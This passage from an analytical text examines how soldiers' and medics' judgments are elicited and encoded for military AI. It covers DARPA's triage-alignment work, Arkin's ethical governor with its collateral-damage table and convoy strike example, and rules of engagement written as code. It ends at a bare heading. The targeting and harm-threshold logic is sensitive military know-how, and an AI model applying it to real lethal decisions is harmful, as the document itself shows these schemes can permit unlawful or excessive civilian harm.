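Phillips and colleagues did their study for the US Army, which wanted to train platoon leaders to clear buildings of enemy fighters. They held nine interviews with seven serving or retired soldiers, ranging from a sergeant who had fought in Somalia to a colonel.

Much of what soldiers described in the interviews is specific enough to write down. Freshly turned earth may hide a booby trap. Wire behind a window stops grenades, so the room may hold people or supplies. If people in a building all avoid its front door, the door is probably booby-trapped. New soldiers stay close to concrete walls for protection, but experienced ones keep away from them because bullets that strike a wall tend to travel along it. The researchers concluded that training did not cover many of the cues and strategies that soldiers had learned from experience.

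They grouped the material under nine headings. Five follow the stages of the task, from securing the perimeter to holding the rooms already cleared. The other four apply throughout: thinking like the enemy, leading subordinates, keeping track of the whole situation, and looking ahead.

None of the nine is about weighing harm to civilians. The platoon leader considers civilians as part of keeping track of the situation, judging whether they are a threat, a help or neutral, and whether that is changing. In a fictional mission the researchers wrote to illustrate their findings, the lieutenant sees one or two civilians near the building, expects no trouble from them and leaves them alone, as his rules of engagement require. A programmer could learn from this how an officer assesses a crowd, but little about how much extra danger the platoon should accept to avoid shooting into one. The omission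 is reasonable in a study meant to improve tactics, but an engineer who wants moral judgment has to ask about it.

The researchers drafted their tables from the first five interviews, then used the drafts to guide the other four, asking those soldiers to fill the gaps. This makes the tables fuller, but the later interviews are weak evidence that experts agree, because those soldiers started from what others had said.

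### Comparing trainees with a panel

ShadowBox is a method for training people with knowledge elicited from experts, without an expert present. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the original version. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed. If the experts disagreed, trainees also see the minority view.

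Klein and Borders tested the method for a US military research program, run by DARPA, that aimed to teach troops to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. In one of the four scenarios, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children, and the trainee has to calm the situation.

The first test involved 59 Marines. Those who saw the experts' answers chose the panel's top option 46 percent of the time in their first scenario and 59 percent in their fourth, a relative improvement of 28 percent after about three hours. Marines who worked through the same scenarios without the experts' answers chose the panel's top option 44 percent of the time in their fourth.

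In the second test, 30 newly commissioned Army officers did the training on tablets in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48 to 58 percent. This result is weaker because the researchers had no comparison group and gave everyone the scenarios in the same order. A third of the officers agreed with the panel less at the end than at the start.

Both tests measure agreement with experts, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how such agreement carries over to performance on the job. Nobody observed the Marines with real civilians. The value of the result therefore depends on the panel, which began with eight experts. The researchers dropped five because their answers did not fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to use each encounter to gain civilians' trust. The five had extensive combat experience but little in working cooperatively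 with civilians.

This looks like the same circularity as when a designer picks the officers whose numbers he finds reasonable. The researchers had some independent grounds for their choice, since the approach came from interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel, including people whose peers and supervisors regarded them as good with civilians. Still, someone decided what good judgment is before the ranking began, and the panel's answers reflect that decision. The exclusions also suggest that combat experience does not give a soldier practiced judgment about civilians.

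Medicine offers better evidence that elicited knowledge can improve results. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reports that training based on such interviews helped doctors at a children's hospital recognize sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and improved outcomes for patients. Doctors can eventually find out whether a child had sepsis, and soldiers can search a car for a bomb. There is no such check on whether an attack was proportionate, so an engineer may have only the panel's judgment to go by.

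ShadowBox could also help with audits. An army could give a machine the same scenarios and compare its rankings with those of the panel, whose members answered without seeing the machine's. Their written reasons would help an auditor understand a mismatch. (A later DARPA program tried to match software to the decisions of individual medics, by measuring attributes of how each one decides.)

### Asking people about values

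Interviews about incidents show how people decide, but a designer may also want to know what people think a weapon should respect. Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch army officer and researcher, has studied this question for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum surveyed military and civilian respondents. Both groups were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones under human control, and both associated autonomous weapons with less respect for human dignity.

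Such a survey can include people who have never commanded anything, and it can show a government which objections soldiers and civilians share. But it gives a programmer much less to work with than the sergeant's table does. "Dignity" is at least as open to interpretation as "excessive", and knowing that a respondent values it does not help a programmer decide how long a machine should wait for a driver to brake. Respondents may also object to the machine making the decision at all, which no change to its settings would resolve.

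### Weak points in the accounts

Incident interviews depend on memory. Boulton and Cole's study took place in 2013, but the specialists described events from between 2000 and 2011, and the researchers had no recordings to check their accounts against. People tend to rebuild old memories from what they have learned since, so the sergeant may remember the tea stall as a clue because the driver turned out to be harmless. Boulton and Cole propose interviewing officers about a recorded training exercise instead. Researchers could then check what the officers saw, but the officers would not be making decisions with lives at stake.

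Experts may also justify themselves. An officer who has killed someone has probably already explained it to investigators in the terms the law requires, and an interviewer may hear the same explanation. Boulton and Cole kept their participants anonymous, which removes some of the pressure to give a safe answer but doesn't remove an officer's need to believe he was right. Choosing only incidents that ended well would make defensiveness less likely, but it would leave out the cases that a machine's designers most need to understand.

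Secrecy is likely to keep many cases from being studied openly too. An officer who approved air strikes may have relied on an informant or an intercepted call that he can't discuss. Interviewers with a security clearance could record such cases, but an outside auditor could not see the evidence behind the resulting rules. The decisions easiest to study in public would then be those of soldiers and police officers on the street, from which an engineer can learn little about how officers at a headquarters weigh civilian deaths against the value of a target.

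Finally, the method needs people who have been through real incidents, who can be scarce. The Army commissioned its study partly because it had comparatively little experience of fighting in cities, and some of the soldiers interviewed had learned to clear buildings mainly from exercises. ShadowBox can spread a few veterans' knowledge among many trainees, but it still needs experienced people to supply the panel's answers. If an enemy changes tactics, an army needs answers from people who have faced the new ones.

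## How DARPA matched AI triage decisions to individual medics

Interviews produce cues and rules that a programmer still has to turn into software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried a way around this work. Its In the Moment program gives a person a series of dilemmas, reduces the answers to a few numbers, and has a machine make the choices that fit those numbers best. The program deals with triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first, and not with targeting. (ASIMOV, a separate DARPA program, concerns ethical tests for autonomous systems.)

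In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), program manager Matt Turek defined difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. Engineers normally test AI against agreed answers, which these decisions lack, so he borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, and researchers accept software whose line falls within the spread of the experts' lines.

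The officers disagreed similarly about how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and a designer would have had to average their answers or choose among them. DARPA's In the Moment program avoids this by matching the machine's decisions to each person separately.

### From a medic's answers to a score

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of 62 dilemmas. Cognitive scientists wrote them to test six attributes, which the researchers took from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. In one dilemma, an ambulance worker is loading a badly hurt man when he learns that the man is an armed robber. The clerk the robber shot is inside the store, just as badly hurt, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Keeping the robber on board scores high on "continuing care", the tendency to stay with a current patient.

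The researcher who wrote each dilemma decided what each choice would count as, and at least one other researcher reviewed the label. A medic who keeps the robber because unloading him would waste time gets the same score as one who keeps him because he believes a medic must never abandon a patient. An interviewer using the critical decision method would have asked each medic why he kept the robber.

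The program's later evaluation used four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

- Merit focus is how far a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far he ranks them by their connection to his own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far he puts his own safety first when triage is dangerous.
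- Search or stay is how far he prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones he has.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that a reliable score required 30 to 50 answers per person for each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one experiment and six in the next. They turned each person's answers into a smooth curve showing how often that person's choices would probably fall at each point on the scale. The curve preserves some of the person's inconsistency, which an average would hide, but with only six answers, each one strongly affects its shape.

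### Picking the nearest option

Kitware, a US software company, built one of the program's decision-making systems. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, only rates each option on each attribute, and the system then uses simple arithmetic on the ratings to choose the patient. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers. The model receives a definition of the attribute and five similar examples with known scores. It rates all the options together so that it can compare them, and writes out its reasoning before it gives a score.

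The system then measures how far each option lies from the person's target. If an option's scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the target's are t₁, t₂ and so on, the distance is

√[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

and the system picks the option with the smallest distance.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives a triage example with one attribute, in-group bias, which was an earlier name for affiliation focus. An Army medic has two patients, a soldier from his own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The target for in-group bias is 90 out of 100. The model scores treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0. The first score is 10 points from the target and the second is 90, so the machine treats the soldier.

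When two attributes matter, the machine has to weigh one against the other. Suppose patient A belongs to the medic's unit and caused an explosion by ignoring a safety order, while patient B belongs to another unit and was hurt rescuing people. The scores and the two medics' targets in this example are invented.

| | Treat A | Treat B |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | 10 | 90 |
| Affiliation focus | 90 | 20 |
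| Distance from first medic's target (merit 40, affiliation 80) | 32 | 78 |
| Distance from second medic's target (merit 80, affiliation 40) | 86 | 22 |

For the first medic's machine, treating A has a distance of √(30² + 10²), or about 32, so it treats A. The second medic's machine treats B. The table doesn't include the patients' wounds, so if A's bleeding got worse, neither machine would change its choice unless the language model changed its scores for merit or affiliation.

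The nearest-option rule can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose a medic's target for affiliation is 60, and every dilemma offers one option scored 100 and another scored 0. The option scored 100 is always nearer, so the machine favors his unit every time. The triage study measures alignment as 1 minus the gap between the target and the average score of the machine's choices, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. This machine would get 0.6, while one that favored the unit in six out of ten cases would get a perfect 1. Options with intermediate scores reduce the problem.

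Adams and colleagues report that their method improved the average alignment score on DARPA's battlefield dilemmas by 31 percent over a baseline in which the same kind of language model chose directly, without an alignment target.

### How much the medics trusted it

The first attempts to link alignment with trust had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link in a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. In their next experiment, they found a link for the preference for saving the most lives. They found one for the preference for patients likely to recover a good quality of life only after recalculating the scores by a new method. Because they changed the method after failing to find this link, it needed confirmation on new participants.

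The later evaluation is better evidence. McVay's team recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analyzed data from 64 of them. Each participant first answered dilemmas, then saw decisions made by three machines: one with the available target closest to the participant's own scores, one with the target furthest from them, and a baseline with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each.

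Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the machine used one attribute and 0.23 when it used several. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the link is weak. Differences in alignment account for about 5 percent of the variation in trust (0.23 squared is about 0.05). If both measures follow a bell curve and two ratings are picked at random, the better-aligned machine has the higher trust rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if alignment and trust were unrelated.

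The true link between alignment and trust could be stronger or weaker than the measured correlation. Showing medics the closest and furthest targets widens the range of alignment, which tends to raise the correlation, while imprecise attribute scores and trust ratings tend to lower it.

The results for delegation look more impressive. With each one-unit rise in alignment, the odds that a medic would prefer to delegate to the aligned machine were 2.75 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 73 percent. This ratio is hard to compare with those from other studies because the size of a unit depends on how the researchers scaled the alignment score. When medics had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

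The 85 percent figure is consistent with the weak correlation. Some medics probably give high trust ratings to everything and others give low ones, which weakens the correlation between alignment and trust. A medic who compares two machines directly can consistently prefer one even if he trusts neither very much.

The forced choices measured whether medics preferred aligned machines to baseline systems. Medics could not keep the decision for themselves or give it to a colleague, so the figure doesn't show that they would hand over 85 percent of their decisions. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* uses 60 and 85 percent to refer to the preference for aligned machines. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) makes a much larger claim, describing DARPA's goal as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 percent.

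British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to the UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, they worked through dilemmas on a computer and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities did or did not match theirs, and said whether they would delegate to him. They learned only afterwards that he was an AI. Withholding this kept their attitudes to machines from distorting the comparison, but it also meant they were deciding whether to trust what they thought was a person. The government's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

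The program has since moved into cyber defense. According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation, although DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) also described possible uses in which people could override the algorithm. Network defenders have to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping the system running. An administrator who suspects an intrusion might shut down a server to protect its data, cutting off the people who need the server.

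Cohn and colleagues also name rules of engagement as a possible application. At the checkpoint, a score for personal safety could replace the sergeant's 50-meter line. A machine matched to a cautious soldier would then fire sooner than one matched to a bold soldier, and the driver's life would depend on whose profile the army had loaded. The program has not tested anything like this.

### Being like someone and being right

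In another of the program's dilemmas, patient A has set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen. Patient B, one of his victims, is bleeding moderately from the upper arm. The baseline machine treats A because his wound is more urgent. The machine with a high target for moral judgment (later called merit focus) treats B because A harmed people on purpose. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows the same reversal with a thief and a less seriously injured person who had tried to stop him.

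A medic who cares a lot about blame will probably trust the machine that treats B, and a medic who doesn't will probably trust the one that treats A. Both pairings would count as successes for alignment, though the machines make opposite choices about the same two patients. The medics' willingness to delegate therefore can't show which decision is right, or whether both are acceptable. A biased medic will find a machine that shares his bias more trustworthy.

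*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes deciding what to do from deciding how to decide. Delegating is a way of deciding how to decide, and people often do it to save effort, which leaves open whether the delegate deserves the task. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate" trust, but a high score can establish such trust only if the medic's own choices are a good standard.

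The program measures trust rather than correctness because of Turek's premise that difficult decisions have no right answer. But some triage questions do have answers that doctors can check, such as whether a patient will die without immediate surgery. A machine that matched a medic's values perfectly could still get these wrong by misreading a wound. DARPA's separate Triage Challenge addresses such questions. According to DARPA, its teams looked for physical signs that predict which casualties need life-saving treatment.

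The written dilemmas also give medics information they would have to find out for themselves in the field, such as who set off the bomb and how badly each patient is bleeding. McVay and colleagues report that scores from the dilemmas predicted behavior in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which medics treated and evacuated patients. The scores therefore carry over to some extent, but they describe a medic's preferences, not how well he notices things.

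Matching a person still has advantages. Armies already rely on experienced medics without proof that each decision is right, and a machine that decides as a known medic would is easier to predict. A language model that has not been matched to anyone also has leanings, which nobody chose. In tests by Hu and colleagues, one model picked the high-attribute option about 61 percent of the time before it had a target. Kitware's system at least shows the preferences as numbers that a commander can reject.

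Medics also answer the dilemmas before they see the machine's choices. An auditor can use their answers to tell when the machine chooses differently from the medic it was matched to, but needs another standard to judge which of the two was wrong.

### What the Geneva Convention allows

The law supplies such a standard for the order of treatment. Under Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), which the United States has ratified, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions or similar criteria. It covers wounded members of armed forces, including the enemy's, and certain other groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, states the rule more broadly in its COVID-19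 guidance, which says that the wounded and sick must receive care without any distinction except a medical one.

A high target for merit or affiliation is hard to reconcile with this. A medic who treats the victim's injured arm before the bomber's abdominal wound is ranking patients by guilt. The case of the soldier and the enemy is less obvious, because the soldier's internal injuries might be more urgent. Treating him first would then be lawful, even though the machine chose him for an unlawful reason. If the two men swapped wounds, a machine that scored only affiliation would still treat the soldier first, because he would still belong to the medic's unit. In the dilemma, the medic's orders are to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally, so the machine would also be ignoring his orders.

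The British trials covered affiliation only as a tiebreaker between patients with comparable injuries. A medic with two equally urgent patients has to start with one of them, but Article 12 makes no exception for ties. Read strictly, it would require him to choose on a ground that favors neither side, such as which patient is nearer.

The other two attributes fit the law better. Article 15 requires armies to search for the wounded and ensure their care, but it doesn't specify how one medic should divide his time, so conscientious medics can differ over whether to search for more wounded or stay with those they have found. How much danger a medic should accept is also partly a matter of judgment.

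There are still good reasons to measure merit and affiliation focus. An army would want to know if its medics favored their own unit, and strong attributes are useful for testing whether a machine can follow a target. The legal problem begins when the machine acts on the score. Cohn and colleagues warn that the quality-of-life attribute could similarly lead a machine to neglect severely disabled patients, and they want official standards to limit personalization. A designer could limit it by having the machine rank patients by medical urgency first and use the medic's profile only for choices that the law leaves open, which would give the profile much less influence than it has in the experiments.

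### If medics stop doing triage

A target score records how a medic answered on a particular day. If machines took over triage, an army could keep using the old scores or measure new medics who had rarely done triage themselves.

Cohn and colleagues treat the attributes as stable psychological traits. If they are right, the scores should stay the same when medics lose practice, so the worry about deskilling doesn't apply to the scores. But the scores would also reflect little of what medics learn from practice. The team's first study scored laypeople and medical professionals on the same attributes.

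Experience may instead change what people prefer. A medic who once treated a prisoner last and watched him bleed to death might answer the next dilemma differently. His old score would then be out of date. His successors, who had only watched a machine decide, would have to imagine what they would do or repeat what they had seen the machine do. If they repeated it, their answers would no longer be independent of the machine's, and an auditor would learn nothing from finding that the two agreed.

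Researchers could test this by giving medics the same dilemmas before and after a year of working with the machine. Cohn and colleagues list changes in decision-makers' profiles over time as a subject for future research.

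## Writing the rules into software as constraints

Programmers can turn the law of war and the rules of engagement into conditions that software can check, and let a weapon fire only when a proposed attack meets them. DARPA's In the Moment program instead starts from a medic's answers, without any written rules.

The fullest design of this kind is the ethical governor, which Arkin's team at Georgia Tech developed between 2007 and 2009, partly with US Army money. Arkin thought robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do. He named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The team built a prototype, ran it on simulated drones, and described the work as a proof of concept.

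### How the governor works

The robot's ordinary control software proposes actions. The governor sits between that software and the weapons and checks every lethal proposal a second time.

If a lethal response proposed for the robot is not ethically permissible, the governor replaces it with a "null response". In the prototype, the drone then carried on with its mission without firing.

The governor checks whether a response belongs to E using a set of constraints, C, made up of prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and describe when the robot must not fire. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement, and describe what it must attack. Each constraint has an explanation for the operator and a logical form for the machine. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated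 AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which blocks an attack when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

The governor works through a proposed attack as follows:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is within the kill zone". A target counts as identified only if the sensor software's certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
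2. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the robot may not fire.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one must apply.
4. It looks for a weapon and a release point that would cause an acceptable amount of harm.
5. If the attack fails any of these checks, the governor blocks it and reports the reason, so that the planning software or the operator can change the plan.

In symbols, the robot may fire only if

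D and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and H

Here D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, the Fs are the prohibitions, the Os are the obligations, and H means that the robot has found an acceptable weapon and release point. Even when the law allows an attack, the robot therefore fires only if a commander has ordered attacks on that type of target.

### How much harm to accept

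The search in step 4 begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software tries different release points, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage at the rest. It keeps the point with the least harm and looks up whether a target of that importance justifies that much harm. If not, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

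The team invented the limits for its demonstrations:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The table resembles the matrices that some armed forces use to support a commander's decision. Here, though, the table determines the decision, and it has no category above "high". It can't block an attack on a level 5 target, however many civilians would die. The law has no such exemption for important targets.

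The search also stops at the first acceptable weapon. If a large bomb passes, the software never checks whether a missile would have spared more civilians, although Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm. A commander would have compared the two, though he might still prefer the bomb because the missile is less likely to destroy the target.

### A convoy beside a hospital

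In one demonstration, a drone carrying missiles and bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone, an area where its orders allow it to attack. There is a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team had set the control software to propose an attack on any enemy it identified.

No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies. The governor starts with a bomb. It rejects a release point from which the blast would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition. It also rejects points from which the blast would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify that. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and allows the attack.

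People had supplied a judgment at every step:

| Step | Result | What people had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | It is an enemy convoy | How certain the identification must be |
| Check the prohibitions | None rules out the attack | Where the kill zone lies and which sites are protected |
| Check the obligations | The order to attack convoys applies | That convoys in this area are worth attacking |
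| Choose a weapon and release point | A bomb, from a point that spares both buildings | How far each weapon's effects reach, how important the convoy is, and how much harm counts as "low" |

The convoy's rating shows how loose these judgments can be. Arkin's team scored the military necessity at 2 and called it "relatively low" when it set up the mission, but called it "moderate" when it explained the strike. On the team's scale, moving from 2 to 3 would raise the limit on harm from low to medium.

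An officer might also wait for the convoy to drive away from the taxi. The governor's search can't find that option because it varies the weapon and the release point, but not the time. The experienced police officers whom Boulton and Cole interviewed stood out for changing their plans in this way.

### The cemetery and the people behind the constraints

A second demonstration re-enacts the US military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which the Associated Press reported in 2006. In the simulation, the control software proposes an attack on enemy soldiers in a cemetery, and the governor blocks it because attacking cultural property is prohibited.

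In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan treat the officers' real decision as the correct answer. The officers decided without seeing the machine's answer, but the programmers knew what the officers had decided, so the match between the two is weak evidence that the governor would get a new case right. It also doesn't show that the governor's answer had the same basis as the officers' decision.

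The programmers had to make choices that the law doesn't settle. Their summary of the rule protects "buildings dedicated to religion, art, science" and historic monuments, and someone decided that a cemetery counts. The code forbids attacking anyone near such places, although the rule forbids attacking the places themselves. For the hospital, by contrast, the programmers allowed attacks on the convoy nearby and ruled out only release points that would damage the hospital.

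Arkin's team wanted a record of who was responsible for such choices. Before a mission, the operator uses a program called the responsibility advisor, which checks his identity and training. He reads the obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and accepts each one. He then accepts any prohibitions that have changed since his training, and types his name to take responsibility for the mission. Arkin's team also assigns responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code. They tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a new user. The test showed that the advisor displayed the right constraints, but not whether an operator would understand or question them.

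The operator can override the governor, which reverses its answer, because the final permission to fire is the exclusive "or" of that answer and the override. One person can stop an attack immediately, but permitting an attack that the governor has blocked should take two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, and the system reports it to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser not to let operators permit blocked attacks at all, so that the system can only "err on the side of not firing".

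Another component, the ethical adaptor, does part of the correction by changing the constraints based on experience. It makes changes only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of each one. The team avoided machine learning methods that leave no readable rules, so an auditor can see exactly what changed. The auditor still needs to know enough about war to judge whether the change was an improvement.

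### Mission orders that software can check

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California left more of the judgment to the people who write the orders. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes mission orders that a commander can read, a robot can carry out and a logic program can check. The method grew out of two decades of work on robots, including underwater vehicles tested at sea.

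An order is a flow chart of goals. Each goal has one exit for success, one for unrecoverable failure, and one for when the robot detects that continuing would break a constraint. The constraint exit is separate because a robot that reaches an ethical limit often has to do something different from one that has simply failed, such as consult a commander before using lethal force. The commander then has to judge the case himself instead of leaving it to the governor, which would apply a table.

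To check an order, software translates it into OWL, a standard language for describing things and the relations between them. The description, called a mission ontology, records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognize. A logic program can then prove that the vehicles can carry out the goals and that no robot breaks a constraint on any path through the order. It can also verify that at least one path might complete the mission.

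The proof depends on the accuracy of those entries. If a planner records that a drone can recognize civilians when it can't, the order still passes. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability, and they leave the meaning of each constraint outside the model. OWL also treats missing facts as unknown instead of false. If every mission must have a commander and nobody has named one, the software may infer that an unnamed commander exists and never flag the gap. The researchers were exploring another tool to fix such problems.

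They also limited what an order can express. They gave up an earlier logic language because it might leave some questions undecidable, and they allowed loops only with a time limit. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use undecidability, the problem these limits avoid, to argue against moral machines. They imagine a robot that must decide whether to release an engineer who may have hidden malicious code in the software for a railway switch. The robot can read all of the code, and the code determines the right decision, but no program can decide every such case correctly.

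The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can always predict whether another program will finish. If program A could do this, someone could write program B, which runs A on B itself and then does the opposite of what A predicts, so A would be wrong about B. This limit matters to an auditor who hopes to prove from a complicated weapon's code how the weapon will always behave. It is a weaker objection to the governor, which checks a fixed list of conditions and could hold fire if it reached no answer. Englert and colleagues also don't claim that a human guard would do better.

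### Rules of engagement as code since 2025

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which officers approve rules of engagement as executable clauses. A planner drafts a mission plan in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs of the plan with rules. Each rule states its condition, what it permits or forbids, and what notice it requires. Before the machine acts, a separate component checks the proposed action and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a named commander. For some types of attack, several officers would have to agree. The clauses still apply if the machine loses contact, and its authority to act lapses when it reaches the limits in the plan.

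Blycha and colleagues illustrate the plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone flight in the mountains, and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The clauses on board limit the drone's maneuvers, so the example doesn't show how a planner would write a clause about "excessive" harm. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) turned written policies into automatic checks on AI agents doing military staff work. They tested the checks in simulated casualty evacuation and supply missions, not on the use of force.

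A language model can draft the code from English rules, which saves work but can introduce errors that nobody notices. In the nonmilitary examples in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three of the four accepted translations contained errors of meaning that gave no warning, and some of the tests for checking the rules were also wrong. Four translations are too few to estimate an error rate, but a similar error could be dangerous at a checkpoint. Suppose soldiers may fire only if a car has ignored a warning and come within 50 meters. If the model writes "or" instead of "and", the code permits fire at every car that comes within 50 meters. The code still runs normally, so someone who understands the purpose of the rule has to catch the mistake.

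Some weapons developers leave the legal assessment to a commander and use software to inform it. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes how Lattice, an interface from the US company Anduril, condenses sensor data so that commanders can confirm a target's identity and evaluate the expected civilian harm before they approve an attack. Anduril tests its systems in simulations and then in flight demonstrations. A clear display can help a commander decide, but the commander still needs to know what harm would be excessive.

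### Perception, open terms and narrow missions

The governor can apply a prohibition perfectly and still permit an unlawful attack if the sensor software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a "major assumption" of its research, though it expected engineers to achieve this eventually.

At the checkpoint, most of the difficulty is in identifying attackers. Suppose the software correctly flags 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent drivers. If 100 out of 1,000 drivers who fail to slow down are attackers, it flags 95 attackers and 45 innocent people, so about a third of the flagged drivers are innocent. If only 10 of the 1,000 are attackers, more than four in five of the flagged drivers are innocent. The chance that a flagged driver is an attacker therefore varies from day to day, and after a bombing like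 the one near Karbala someone has to adjust the threshold.

Open legal terms would remain a problem even with perfect sensors. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) raises the same concern as HCSS about numerical thresholds and adds that they can narrow human judgment. The governor's table has this effect. A commander who thinks its limit on civilian harm is too strict for a particular attack can get around it by raising the target's score from 2 to 3. The log would then record a judgment about the target, although his disagreement was about civilian harm. DARPA accepts a similar narrowing in the call for research for its ASIMOV program, which limits the work to doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and "ethical standards that can be enumerated".

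Arkin proposes keeping missions narrow and having the robot hold fire when in doubt. People confirm the area and the types of target in advance, and the robot must confirm the target again before it fires. If it can't identify the target with enough certainty, it can wait or move to get a better view.

Holding fire when in doubt works well for a mission against tanks in an empty desert. It works less well when other people depend on the robot, because a machine that held fire whenever it was uncertain would let a bomber reach the soldiers behind it. The rule also doesn't stop the robot from firing on a misidentified target when the software assigns the identification a certainty above the threshold.

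Marking out a small area doesn't necessarily make the mission simple. Arkin's team drew only two kill zones for its demonstrations, and one contained a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. A commander would have to judge whether the governor could handle such places before sending the robot there, and none of the constraints in the demonstrations checks that decision.

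## Training targeting models on human decisions

Arkin's governor could apply its rule about convoys only after other software had recognized a convoy. Engineers usually build such software by training a model on thousands of pictures that people have labeled, rather than by writing rules. They can train a targeting model the same way to identify, rank or recommend people or objects as targets. Labeled examples then make up most of the model's specification, and any soldier's judgment in it comes from the labels.

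### What goes into a label

Suppose an army wants a model that sorts cars approaching a checkpoint. Analysts watch thousands of old video clips and label each one "threat" or "harmless". The model reduces a clip to numbers, such as the car's speed and distance, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this many times. Engineers then test the model on labeled clips that they kept out of training, and someone chooses the score at which it raises an alarm.

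An analyst can label a clip correctly without being able to say why, so labels may preserve tacit knowledge that an interviewer would miss. But the labels don't give the model the reasons behind them. The sergeant who told his gunner to wait had noticed the low sun and the men at the tea stall. A model trained on the label "harmless" might learn to allow for the sun, or it might learn that white cars are safe.

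Labels also depend on when people made them. A model trained only on labels from the troops near Karbala would have no information about the suicide bombing that had made fast cars more suspicious.

A tired analyst who occasionally mislabels a video clip does little damage, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but mistakes that all the labelers share remain. If helicopter crews label every man digging at night as a bomber, the model will learn to do the same, and a test labeled by the same crews won't reveal the error.

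### Project Maven

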